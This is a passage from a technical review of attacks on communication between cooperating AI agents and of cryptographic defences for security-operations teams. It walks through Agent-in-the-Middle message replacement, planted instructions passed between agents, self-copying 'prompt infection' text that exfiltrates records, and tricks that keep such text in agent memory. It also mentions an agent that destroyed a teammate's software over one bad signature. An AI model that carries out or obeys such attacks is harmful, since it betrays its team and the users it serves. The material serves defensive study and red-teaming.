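The untargeted attack would probably cause an unnecessary analysis, with a penalty of half a point. The maximum attack aims only at the block. The weighted attack aims mainly at the block but gives some weight to a needless restore, which is easier to cause and still carries a penalty of two points.

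This reasoning assumes that the agents' scores are accurate. If an agent wrongly scores an action as terrible, the attacker will push the agent towards an action that is harmless or even useful.

### Results with shared observations and RIAL

Standen and colleagues tested the attack in five simulated tasks. In one, three agents have to find their way to a location. In two others, three predators hunt six prey; one version allows movement in four directions, and the other also allows diagonal moves. In the last two, cars have to cross junctions without colliding. The small version has one junction and up to five cars, and the large one has four junctions and up to 20 cars.

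In some teams, the agents sent each other their complete observations. In the others, they used Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), a method from the same 2016 paper as DIAL. A RIAL agent chooses each message from a fixed set, just as it chooses an action, and learns through rewards which message to send. The agents in this experiment had four possible messages, each a pair of numbers such as $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$.

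The table gives the team's reward without an attack and with an attack on about half of all steps, using the maximum loss function. Higher numbers are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Shared observations, no attack | Shared observations, attacked | RIAL, no attack | RIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Hunting, four directions | 42.4 | 34.6 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
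| Hunting, with diagonals | 35.6 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| Small traffic task | −1.33 | −9.82 | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| Large traffic task | −28.2 | −218.4 | −25.8 | −24.9 |

The attack had its largest effect in the large traffic task with shared observations, where misleading only one car at a time raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to 18.03. The team loses ten points for each collision, so the extra collisions account for about 179 of the 190 points it lost.

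This task also shows that an attack with a high success rate can do little damage. A rival attack, which used the ratio between the highest and lowest scores to decide when to strike, changed the victim's action every time it struck, but the reward fell only to −29.4 and collisions stayed at 0.16. The maximum-loss attack changed the action 99% of the time and caused more than a hundred times as many collisions.

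Each car can only stop or go, so every successful attack on a given car at a given moment causes the same wrong action. The difference in harm probably comes from which car is attacked and when. With two actions, the gradient of the untargeted loss tends to be largest when their scores are nearly equal, so the attacker picks moments when the choice hardly matters. The gradient of the maximum loss tends to be largest when one action is clearly better.

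Other results from the same task fit this explanation. When Standen and colleagues kept their method of choosing messages but switched to the untargeted loss, the reward fell only to −31.7. With the maximum loss and randomly chosen messages, it fell to −227.7, so choosing the messages carefully added nothing here. An older timing rule, which attacks when the best and worst scores are furthest apart, lowered the reward to −188.7 with the untargeted loss. When the attacks covered three quarters of all steps, this rule lowered the reward the most, to −261.1.

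Some attacks improved the team's performance. In the navigation task with shared observations, attacking a quarter of the steps with the maximum loss raised the reward from 1.56 to 1.98. The RIAL team improved from 0.68 to 1.20 under the same attack. Standen and colleagues suggest that these teams had learned a mediocre strategy in training, and that the forced actions sometimes made them depart from it. They acknowledge that this undermines their assumption that the agents' scores are accurate.

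The new methods made the attack more effective in half of the 30 scenarios (five tasks, two ways of communicating and three attack rates). Choosing messages by gradient worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 of the 30, though some of these showed no clear difference. The results are stronger evidence that some messages can cause serious harm than that choosing by gradient is the best way to find them.

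### Why RIAL held up better

RIAL did not resist every attack. In the navigation task, the team lost two thirds of its reward. But in the large traffic task, the maximum-loss attack on half of the steps almost never changed the victim's action, and the slight improvement in reward was probably due to chance.

One possible reason is that the RIAL agents made little use of their messages. If an agent ignores a message, the gradient is zero and no change to the message can affect its decision. The RIAL team did as well in the large traffic task as the team that shared everything, so it may not have needed much communication. Standen and colleagues did not test the teams with messages switched off, which would have shown whether the RIAL agents relied on them.

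The limit on the size of the change also protects RIAL in a way that a real network might not. The closest valid messages, such as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, are a distance of 2 apart, but the attacker can move a message by at most 1. The experiment therefore never tested what happens when an attacker replaces one valid message with another.

This also suggests a simple defence, which Standen and colleagues propose but did not test. The receiver could replace every incoming message with the nearest valid one, which would undo any change shorter than 1. The attacker would then have to substitute a whole message. How much the defence helps depends on how many valid messages there are and how far apart they are.

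Message formats also differ in how well they withstand accidental errors. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, warn that even mild interference can badly distort plain numerical messages, such as lists of action scores. This matters less on digital links because the receiver normally discards any packet that fails an error check, as Hu and colleagues note. An ordinary error check does not stop an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new check value to match.

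### What this means for network defenders

Standen and colleagues name cyber security as an application of multi-agent systems, but none of their five tasks involves a computer network. This is surprising because Standen was also the first author of the 2021 paper on CybORG, which Popa and colleagues cite as the source of their simulator. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that alters the messages between trained defenders in CybORG or a similar simulator.

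The closest experiments changed the attacker's behaviour on the network and left the agents' messages unaltered. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan intrusions against trained defenders, and a second model turned each plan into code for the simulated attacker. Compared with the standard scripted attacker, this worsened the results of four CAGE 4 defenders by 628% on average. In another simulator, CyberWheel, it reduced the defender's reward by more than 99%. An altered message could easily create the kind of unfamiliar situation in which these defenders failed.

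*Canaries and Whistles* (2023) uses an earlier CybORG competition in which malware on drones disrupts a communication network. The messages at risk come from people on the ground who use the drones to communicate. *BARD-MARL* (2026) studies compromised agents in a team with learned communication, but its agents control traffic lights.

The results for shared observations would matter most to defenders that send each other long lists of numbers. Several of the simulated defenders send one-bit or eight-bit messages instead. The smallest possible change to these messages is a flipped bit, which may produce another valid message, so rounding to the nearest valid message would not help.

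In a case study in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), defenders warn each other about compromised machines with eight-bit messages, using three bits for the subnet and four for the machine. Each defender checks whether a warning concerns its own subnet. Flipping a subnet bit would send the warning to the wrong defender or to none, and the right one would ignore it. Flipping a machine bit would point the right defender to the wrong machine. An attacker who knew the message format could make either change without computing gradients.

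Short messages are also easier to test. An eight-bit message has only 255 possible replacements, so a defender's developers could try them all in thousands of recorded situations and note which ones change the action and how much value the team loses. If an attacker can alter the messages from four teammates at once, there are $2^{32}$ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Testing them all in each situation would be impractical, but a gradient could help find the worst ones.

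How an organisation deploys its agents determines whether a real attacker could know enough to calculate gradients. KEEP's trained network is public, so anyone attacking a team that used it unchanged would already have a copy. In other systems, such as the one Hu and colleagues build on, all agents share the same parameters, so stealing the software from one machine would reveal how every agent decides. The attacker would still need to know what the agents currently observe. An intruder with that much access would already know which machines the defenders suspect, and might find it simpler to avoid those machines than to alter messages.

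A useful test on a simulated network would start with a team that depends on its messages, such as the DIAL agents. In CAGE 4, messages bring little benefit, so even a perfect attack on them might have no effect. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* explains that each intruder there mostly scans within its own part of the network, so defenders rarely need to warn each other.

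Such a test would also have to measure more than the total score. Rice and colleagues found that 41% of the points KEEP loses in CAGE 4 are penalties for restoring machines. An altered message that prompted many pointless restores could therefore greatly lower the score without letting the intruder get any further, while one that delayed the response to a real intrusion by a few steps might barely affect it. Counting the machines the intruder controls, with and without altered messages, would distinguish these cases.

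## Altering the text messages of language-model agents

Text messages are easier to alter than numerical ones. An attacker can use a language model to read a message between two agents and write a plausible false replacement, without knowing anything about the model that will receive it. Altering numerical messages usually requires a copy of the receiver's network or a lot of practice against the team.

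He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, built an attack on this principle and called it Agent-in-the-Middle.

### How Agent-in-the-Middle works

The attacker picks one agent as the victim and places an outside language model on every channel that leads to it. The outside model can read and replace any message sent to the victim. It cannot change the victim's instructions or tools, or the messages between other agents. It has information about the team's task, but not about which agents exchange messages or which models they use.

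1. In round $t$, the other agents send the victim a set of messages, $M^t$.
2. The outside model reads them, together with the text it wrote in the previous round, and judges whether the victim is moving towards the attacker's goal.
3. It writes a new text, which the victim receives instead of the genuine messages:

$$\hat M^t = f\left(\hat M^{t-1}, M^t, \text{goal}\right)$$

4. The victim replies to its teammates in its own name.

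The reply in step 4 is authentic. A teammate who checked who sent it and whether anyone had changed it on the way would find nothing wrong, because the alteration happened one step earlier.

The judgement in step 2 lets the attack adapt. If a teammate objects to the victim's odd proposal, the outside model reads the objection first and can supply an answer. This helps in a discussion, but in a one-way chain the victim speaks only once, so the attack has to work at the first attempt.

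He and colleagues tested the attack on teams built with AutoGen and Camel, two software frameworks for connecting language-model agents. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, answered multiple-choice biology and physics questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and wrote short programs for two standard sets of exercises, HumanEval and MBPP.

The attacker had one of two goals. The first was refusal of service, where the team declines to do the task. An attacker who controls the channel could also block the victim's messages, but the other agents could then still finish the task, whereas messages that argue for refusal may persuade them not to. The second goal was to make the team produce a prescribed output. In the quizzes, this was the letter four places after the correct one, such as F instead of B. In the programming tasks, it was code with an added function that lists the files in a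 user folder, disguised as a safety check.

### Results by communication structure

The table shows how often the attack reached its goal in AutoGen, in percent.

| Task and goal | Chain | Tree | All to all | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, altered answer | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Physics, altered answer | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval, added function | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
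| MBPP, added function | 96.9 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 76.8 |
| Biology, refusal | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Physics, refusal | 90.1 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 70.8 |
| HumanEval, refusal | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| MBPP, refusal | 85.9 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 65.8 |

In the chain of three agents, only the first received the question, the second was the victim, and the third gave the answer, so the third received only information that had passed through the victim. In the all-to-all team, three agents debated and a separate model drew the conclusion from the whole discussion. The tree had two parents with two children each, and the attacker intercepted messages to one child.

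He et al. conclude that chains are the most vulnerable. This is clearly true for altered quiz answers, but in the other six rows the chain is close to the all-to-all team, and in three of them it does slightly better. He et al. suggest that an extra function is easy to accept because the program still works. An answer of F to a question with four options stands out, so agents in a discussion have more reason to challenge it.

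The victim's position mattered as much as the structure. In the all-to-all team, where agents spoke in a fixed order, targeting the third speaker instead of the second raised the attacker's success rate at altering biology answers from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the chain's rate. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of a child raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. The chain's victim was one step from the final answer, while the tree's victim was further away and had five teammates instead of two. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of structure, position and team size.

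The wording of the false messages also mattered. He et al. wrote three versions with increasing authority, supporting arguments and insistence. Against the tree in AutoGen, these altered 19.5%, 27.1% and 40.7% of biology answers. For refusals, even the weakest version worked 79.8% of the time. The main results all use the strongest version, so an attacker who wrote less forceful messages would do worse on some tasks.

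Some of the reported numbers conflict. For altered biology answers in Camel, the comparison of structures gives 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for all to all, but the comparison of positions and the results on wording give these two numbers the other way round. The comparison of structures probably has them swapped, which changes which structure appears to resist better. Some HumanEval numbers also differ between the comparisons of structures and positions, in one case by 13 points.

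The 43.9% for the all-to-all team in AutoGen is also uncertain because He and colleagues are inconsistent about which model the attacker used. They say it was GPT-4o unless they specify otherwise, but elsewhere they attribute 43.9% to an attacker using the older GPT-3.5-turbo and give 57.9% for GPT-4o. If the second account is right, the table understates what the stronger attacker could do against this team.

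### MetaGPT and ChatDev

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. MetaGPT passes the work from a product manager to an architect, a project manager, an engineer and finally a tester, who can check the code but not change it. ChatDev divides the work into phases, and two agents discuss each phase before the next one begins.

The attacker's goal was again to add the extra function. These are the results on HumanEval.

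| System | Victim | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Product manager | 90.4% |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 98.3% |
| MetaGPT | Project manager | 97.6% |
| MetaGPT | Engineer | 75.7% |
| ChatDev | Chief product officer | 0% |
| ChatDev | Chief executive | 0% |
| ChatDev | Chief technology officer | 52.7% |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 60.1% |

Of the agents attacked in MetaGPT, the last in the line resisted best, the opposite of the pattern in the debates. An agent's distance from the final answer therefore does not reliably predict its risk.

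The zeros in ChatDev come from its strict phases, each with a set goal and output. In the first phase, for example, the agents may discuss only what form the product should take, which leaves no place for code. Attacks on the chief executive and the chief product officer also failed on MBPP and on a third set of larger software projects. But these results apply only to attacks meant to insert code. Someone who wanted the team to build the wrong kind of product would target these two agents, and He and colleagues did not test that.

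### Tests on later models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates above describe an older model. Other researchers have since repeated the attack on different models. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, ran it on Llama-3.1-70B as a baseline for their own attack. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Google released in April 2026. The table compares how often the attack produced altered quiz answers.

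| Test | Chain | Tree | All to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, GPT-4o in AutoGen | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% |
| Yan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | 71.5% | 47.6% | 57.8% |
| Lun and colleagues, Gemma 4 in AutoGen | 20.1% | 57.9% | 83.7% |
| Lun and colleagues, Gemma 4 in Camel | 89.8% | 1.4% | 26.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two cover biology, and Yan and colleagues averaged over all three strengths of wording. Lun and colleagues used 707 questions from science and technology and counted every wrong answer that the manipulation caused. They consider their absolute rates only indicative because they had to rebuild the attack.

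The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the framework, with the same model, questions and attacker. From one to the other, the chain went from the safest structure to by far the most dangerous, so knowing which agents talk to each other is not enough to predict how well a team will resist. AutoGen and Camel present messages to their agents differently, which may explain the reversal, but Lun and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

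Programming tasks remained easy to attack. With Gemma 4 in AutoGen, the attack succeeded on every task in every structure. In Camel, its success rate ranged from 16% to 59%, depending on the structure and the exercises. Against MetaGPT running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, its success rate was 90% on HumanEval and 100% on MBPP.

In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied more varied work. They used five fairly small open models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. In each run, an outside model replaced the messages on a single channel with relevant but false information, while the rest of the team worked normally. They counted the tasks that the team solved correctly without an attack but got wrong with one.

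One team of agents in the study handled customer requests for refunds, exchanges and repairs. A database agent read the purchase records, a policy agent had the rules, and a supervisor oversaw the case. Each had access only to the information its role required. An attacker who changed the database agent's report could turn a refusal into an approval. The attack succeeded in about 35% of cases in chains and about 10% in a mesh, where every agent can message every other.

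When identical agents debated a question that all of them could read, the rate was only about 7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the information is distributed. An agent that can read the question can work out the answer and notice an error, but a supervisor that has never seen the purchase records has nothing to compare a false report with.

In customer service, a fifth of the channels also accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Some of this concentration must be chance, because the team had only 20 tasks and picking the worst channels after seeing the results favours those where attacks succeeded by luck. But Li and colleagues also ranked the channels using only the communication graph and runs without an attack. The top fifth of that ranking accounted for 42.9% of the successes, against 22.0% for a random choice, so some channels do matter more than others. An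 attacker could use the same ranking to choose targets, since altering the two highest-ranked channels worked 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random ones.

### Instructions that pass between agents

Agent-in-the-Middle requires the attacker to control a channel. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested an attacker who controls only something that an agent reads, such as a document or a tool's output. The target was a team of six agents that analysed company filings. An orchestrator divided the work among agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance checks and the final output. An attack succeeded if it made an agent do something outside its permitted role.

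They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 attempts each. Four of these types involved messages between agents.

| Attack between agents | Success |
|---|---|
| An agent's answer contains instructions for the next agent | 36% |
| A message imitates the format of system messages | 34% |
| A very long answer pushes the receiver's own instructions out of its context window | 28% |
| An agent requests work from agents outside the planned path | 26% |

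The average success rate was 31%. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, attacks on the orchestrator's coordination 28%, and attacks through user input 19%. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one type of attack, despite instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates. A team that used only one of them would probably have seen somewhat lower rates. The study is recent, but all three models are old, so its rates are not current.

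They then added four defences, first separately and then together. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters on everything that enters or leaves an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
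| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The drop from 31% to 2.8% is hard to explain by signatures alone. If a planted document misleads a genuine agent, that agent will sign its harmful answer like any other. Paul and Nandy credit signing with stopping three of the four types of attack between agents. Even if it stopped all three completely, the 28% for overlong answers would still put the average across the four types at 7%. The test messages may have lacked signatures that a misled agent would have supplied, or the record of origin may have helped the receivers reject those messages.

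The result for filters is also strange. They inspected messages between agents and limited their length, yet made no difference to attacks between agents.

Paul and Nandy put the overall attack success rate at 31.2% without the added defences and 4.2% with all four. The first number matches their table, but the table's last row averages 3.2%, not 4.2%, when weighted by the number of attack types. The defences added little time, 225 milliseconds to a run that took 4.8 seconds, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

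The attempts were also fixed before the defences were added. Two researchers wrote the first versions and revised those that failed, but to get past the agents' instructions, not signatures or filters. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies testing against fixed attacks as a common weakness in such evaluations, and notes that defences usually do worse against attackers who can adapt.

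Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a ten-agent team that ran on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Malicious instructions in retrieved content succeeded in 61% to 72% of attempts, and an impostor that answered in place of another agent succeeded in 76% to 78%. False results that the orchestrator accepted without a second opinion succeeded in 79% to 83% of attempts, and false signals that the work was finished succeeded in 81% to 86%. The team had a reviewer, a critic and a validator, but it recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks.

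Bappy and colleagues call instructions in retrieved content the most effective attack. This attack reduced the accuracy of the final answers the most, although it had the lowest success rates. The success rates are a poor basis for comparing attacks because each attack had its own definition of success. For example, a planted instruction counted as successful once it had passed two agents without being flagged, even if a later agent caught it.

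They also conclude that the team's design matters much more than the model, since the three models had similar rates. But Naik and colleagues found large differences between models in the OMNI-LEAK experiments, so a model other than these three might resist better.

Neither Paul and Nandy nor Bappy and colleagues report how well the same attacks work against a single agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of 197 works, that such comparisons are necessary. If an attack succeeds just as often after the researcher removes the links between agents, it exploits a weakness in the model, and the team does not contribute to its success. Yang and colleagues also point out that interaction between agents sometimes makes a system safer.

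### How an instruction spreads

An instruction that misleads one agent often spreads no further, because the agent acts on it without repeating it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed that an attacker can overcome this by planting text that also tells each agent to pass the whole text on to the next. The text can assign different jobs to different agents and include a note where they add data. In one test, a document-reading agent passed the text to a database agent, which added confidential records to the note, and a coding agent then wrote the program that sent the records out.

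Lee and Tiwari found that when every agent saw the full message history, an attacker's text could reach the whole team even if it did not copy itself. When agents saw only part of the history, such text rarely reached more than two agents. Self-copying text still spread, but it succeeded about 20% less often than with the full history.

GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, was less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely ignored the instruction but often made mistakes in copying it or carrying it out. These mistakes protected the team more often than GPT-4o's tendency to ignore the instruction did.

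They also simulated a small town in which agents talk in random pairs. Suppose that $x_t$ of $n$ agents carry the instruction after turn $t$, that every agent talks to one other per turn, and that a share $\beta$ of contacts between a carrier and a non-carrier pass it on. On average,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \beta\, x_t\, \frac{n - x_t}{n - 1}$$

If $\beta$ is close to 1, the number of agents carrying the instruction nearly doubles each turn at first. Growth slows once most conversations are between agents that already have it. With ten agents and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 2, 3.8, 6.4, 9.0 and 10 carriers after the first five turns. Lee and Tiwari measured an average of 4.7 turns until all ten had the instruction, so nearly every contact must have passed it on. In a town of 50 agents, reaching everyone took about 11 turns.

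The instruction's spread depended on the agents' memories. Before each conversation, an agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated importance, and it normally gave the instruction about 2 out of 10, so the instruction stopped spreading within a few turns. When the text also caused the model to rate it 10, the instruction stayed in memory and reached every agent. A SOC team that saves lessons from old cases could have the same weakness if a language model decides which lessons to keep.

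Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Adding a special symbol to mark all text from agents stopped every attack, but the attacks were handwritten, and the researchers had already found a way past the symbol when it was used alone.

Later work moved beyond small simulations. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-spreading instruction that moves in several steps through a production-scale agent ecosystem, where agents run for long periods with broad access to their machines. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) covers spread between platforms and finds that an agent's read operations can be more dangerous than its write operations. This is a problem for defensive agents because they can give up permission to change a machine but must still read to do their job.

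### What carries over to security work

Nobody appears to have published a test that alters the messages between language-model agents in a SOC. The closest experiments put hostile text in the evidence, as Pandey and Bhujang did with their log entries. *OpenSec* (2026) tests whether incident-response agents take the right action when the evidence is hostile, for example when it contains planted instructions meant to trigger needless containment. GPT-5.2 ordered containment at the fourth step, before the intruder had moved to another machine, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before ordering it. Early containment stops a real intruder sooner but leaves little time for other evidence to contradict a false warning.

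In most multi-agent systems for sorting alerts, every agent reads and adds to one shared record of the case, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). The paper cites studies of other tasks in which agents conformed to earlier answers and early errors spread through the shared record. An attacker might therefore need to alter only the first entry.

The quiz results are a poor guide to such a team, and probably too optimistic. GPT-4o can answer many biology questions without help, and an answer of F is visibly wrong. A response agent cannot determine from its training whether server 7 is infected, and a message that names server 9 instead looks normal. The customer service team is a better comparison because its supervisor had to approve or deny a request using facts available only to other agents, much as a reviewer in a SOC approves or rejects a containment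 order. Its 10% to 35% success rates came from small models and a single altered channel, so they may not apply to a SOC that runs on stronger models.

The programming results have a more direct counterpart in detection engineering, where an attacker could add an exception for one address to an otherwise unchanged rule. As with the extra function, the rule would still work on the test cases, so a reviewer would have to ask why the exception was there.

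Refusals would be easier to notice, because a team can send a human analyst every case that its agents decline. An attacker could still benefit from causing many refusals at once, since the analysts would then have to find the real intrusion in a long queue.

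## Encrypting, signing and authenticating messages

Agent-in-the-Middle works only if the victim accepts text that its teammates did not write. An agent can use standard cryptography to reject such text.

### A protected warning, step by step

Suppose again that agent A monitors server 7 and agent B runs the firewall. A wants to tell B to cut off server 7.

1. Before any of this happens, the operator gives each agent a name and a private key that only that agent holds. A registry that B trusts lists the matching public key for each name.
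2. A and B use their private keys to prove who they are, and agree on a secret session key $k$.
3. A gives its warning a serial number $n$, one higher than that of its last message to B, and a time stamp $s$.
4. A encrypts the warning $m$ with the session key, which produces the unreadable text $c$.
5. A computes a tag $t$, a short check value that depends on the session key and on everything B needs to verify.
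6. B computes the tag again and compares. It rejects the message if the tags differ, if the serial number is not higher than the last one it accepted, or if the time stamp is too old. Only then does B decrypt the warning and consider acting on it.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are

$$c = \text{Enc}_k(m), \qquad t = \text{Tag}_k(A, B, n, s, c)$$

TLS, the protocol that makes HTTPS secure, handles all of this except the time stamp and the registry. On an ordinary website only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. This suits agents because each must verify the other's identity.

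If A and B skipped the identity check, an attacker on the path between them could agree on one key with A and another with B, then decrypt each message, change it and encrypt it again.

Encryption without a tag also fails. Many encryption methods combine each bit of the message with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted message. In the eight-bit report from the CAGE 4 example, bits 5 and 6 meant an intruder with user access. Suppose the secret stream for that report is 11001 01 0.

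| | Genuine | After the attacker flips bit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | 11011 11 1 | 11011 01 1 |
| Decrypted | 00010 10 1 | 00010 00 1 |

The attacker has turned an intruder into an all-clear without the key and without reading anything. A tag would have exposed the change.

The table below adds the protections one at a time and assumes that A and B have checked each other's identity.

| Protection | What it prevents | What an attacker on the channel can still do |
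|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Reading the warning | Change it blindly, replay it, delay it, block it, observe the traffic |
| Tag | Changing or forging it | Replay it, delay it, block it, observe the traffic |
| Serial number | Replaying it | Delay it, block it, observe the traffic |
| Time stamp | Delivering it after it has expired | Delay it briefly, block it, observe the traffic |

None of these protections helps if the attacker controls A.

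### Blocked messages and visible traffic

B can notice a missing message only if it knows when to expect one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a classic paper on computer systems with faulty or hostile parts, work out how long B has to wait. Suppose A should start preparing a report at time $T$ on its own clock, preparing and delivering it takes at most $\mu$, and the two clocks differ by at most $\tau$. If nothing has arrived by

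$$T + \mu + \tau$$

on B's clock, B can conclude that something is wrong.

For example, suppose A reports every ten seconds, with $\mu$ = 5 seconds and $\tau$ = 1 second. An attacker who starts blocking just after one report has up to 16 seconds before B notices. That leaves B little time against an intruder as fast as the 27-second record reported by CrowdStrike. A language model's response time varies, so the operator has to choose a large $\mu$. An ordinary program can send the regular reports instead of the model.

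Sending reports at regular intervals also hides information that encryption does not. In the one-bit scheme of Contractor and colleagues, where silence can stand for 0, anyone watching the link can read the message without decrypting it. If the agents send a packet of the same length at every step, an observer learns nothing from the traffic, and the receiving agent no longer mistakes a blocked alert for a quiet subnet.

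Text messages leak information less directly. A sudden exchange between the triage agent and the response agent suggests that the team has found something, even to an intruder who cannot read the messages. Padding and dummy messages can disguise such exchanges, but they add traffic. On a battlefield this may be a bad trade, since a vehicle that transmits constantly is easier to find.

### Messages that pass through a relay

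TLS protects a message only while it travels over a single connection. If A sends its warning through a message queue, the queue decrypts it and encrypts it again for B. Whoever controls the queue can change the warning before it is encrypted again, and both connections will still look secure.

A digital signature solves this because it is attached to the message itself. Agent A computes the signature with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The *card signing* page in the documentation for AG2, an agent framework, likewise explains that a signature on an Agent Card remains valid after the card has been cached or passed through a registry.

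Specialists' signatures do not carry over to a summary of their reports, however, because changing a single word invalidates a signature. An orchestrator that condenses three reports into one paragraph can sign the paragraph, but this proves only that the orchestrator wrote it. To check the summary against the reports, a team has to attach the signed originals and have a program compare them.

### The cost for very short messages

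An authentication tag has the same length regardless of the message's length. A 128-bit tag adds little to a written incident summary, but it makes an eight-bit message 17 times as long. Agents that act in fixed steps don't need to send a serial number, because they can each count the steps and include the count when computing the tag.

On an ordinary network, even a one-byte message travels in a packet with at least 28 bytes of addressing and control data, so the tag makes the whole packet about 55% longer rather than 17 times as long. The added length matters mainly on slow radio links with their own compact formats.

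A designer could authenticate 16 messages with one tag, which would only double the traffic, but the receiver would have to wait for the last message before it could verify the first. The other option is to use a shorter tag. A 16-bit tag would make each message three times its original length, and a random guess would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct.

How safe this is depends on the number of tries. In a CAGE 4 episode, five defenders each receive four messages at each of 500 steps, or 10,000 in total. An attacker who replaced every one with a forgery would get at least one accepted with probability

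$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{65536}\right)^{10000} \approx 14\%$$

The thousands of rejected forgeries would reveal the attack long before then. A short tag may therefore be enough where a single false message does little damage, but it is a poor choice for an order that can disconnect a server.

These odds hold only if the attacker has to guess. Lamport and colleagues describe a signature that takes very little computation. It multiplies the message by a secret odd number and keeps only the last binary digits of the result. They recommend it for catching random faults, but an attacker who saw the message 3 with the signature 15 could work out that the secret number was 5.

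When a message has an invalid tag, B should discard it, raise an alarm and continue to accept messages from A with valid tags. If B instead stopped accepting anything from A after a few failures, an attacker could cut A off by sending messages with invalid tags in its name. Blue-17 in the NATO scenario made a much worse mistake when it destroyed a teammate's software over one invalid signature.

### What signatures add when an agent lies

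Signatures have another advantage over tags that matters when a member of the team may be lying. Lamport and colleagues illustrate the problem with generals who surround a city and have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of the generals are traitors. Agents face the same problem when they have to agree on whether to isolate a server.

Suppose agent A monitors server 7, agent B runs the firewall and agent C directs customers to whichever servers are available. If A orders "isolate", B should cut off server 7 and C should send customers elsewhere. If only B acts, C keeps sending customers to a server they cannot reach. The team therefore needs two guarantees:

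- All honest agents that receive the order act in the same way.
- If A is honest, they do what A ordered.

B and C compare what A told them, in case A gave them different orders. One of the three agents may be lying.

| | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A ordered | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Isolate | Isolate | Leave | C |
| Case 2 | Isolate | Leave | Leave | A |

In both cases, B receives "isolate" from A and a claim from C that A ordered "leave". A is honest in case 1, so B has to isolate the server. Since B cannot tell the cases apart, it has to isolate the server in case 2 as well.

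The same reasoning applies to C. In case 2 it received "leave" from A and can't rule out that B is lying about A's order, so it has to leave the server alone. B and C are both honest and follow the only rule available to them, yet they do opposite things. No better rule or extra round of messages can prevent this.

A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. If C lies, B has "isolate" from A, "leave" from C and "isolate" from D, and the majority is right. If A lies, then B, C and D are all honest and pass on exactly what they received. Each ends up with the same three orders and reaches the same majority. In general, a team with $f$ liars needs at least

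$$n \geq 3f + 1$$

agents. The number of messages grows quickly. With one liar and four agents, a single order takes nine messages. With two liars and seven agents, the method of Lamport and colleagues takes 156.

Signatures change the result because a lying agent can no longer misreport what another agent said. In case 1, C would need A's signature on an order to leave the server online, and it cannot forge one, so B ignores C's claim and isolates the server. In case 2, B and C show each other their signed orders and find that they contradict each other. Either A is lying or it has lost control of its key, so B and C both follow a default that the operator chose in advance, such as leaving the server online and alerting an analyst.

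If messages are signed, three agents can reach agreement despite one liar by exchanging four messages. A team of five, the number of defenders in CAGE 4, can tolerate one liar if messages are unsigned and three if they are signed.

The limit of $3f + 1$ assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one and that it can detect a missing message. Mutual TLS therefore only gives a team what the unsigned case already assumes. The tags do not help either, because A and B share the key that produces them, so B could have made up any tag that it shows to C.

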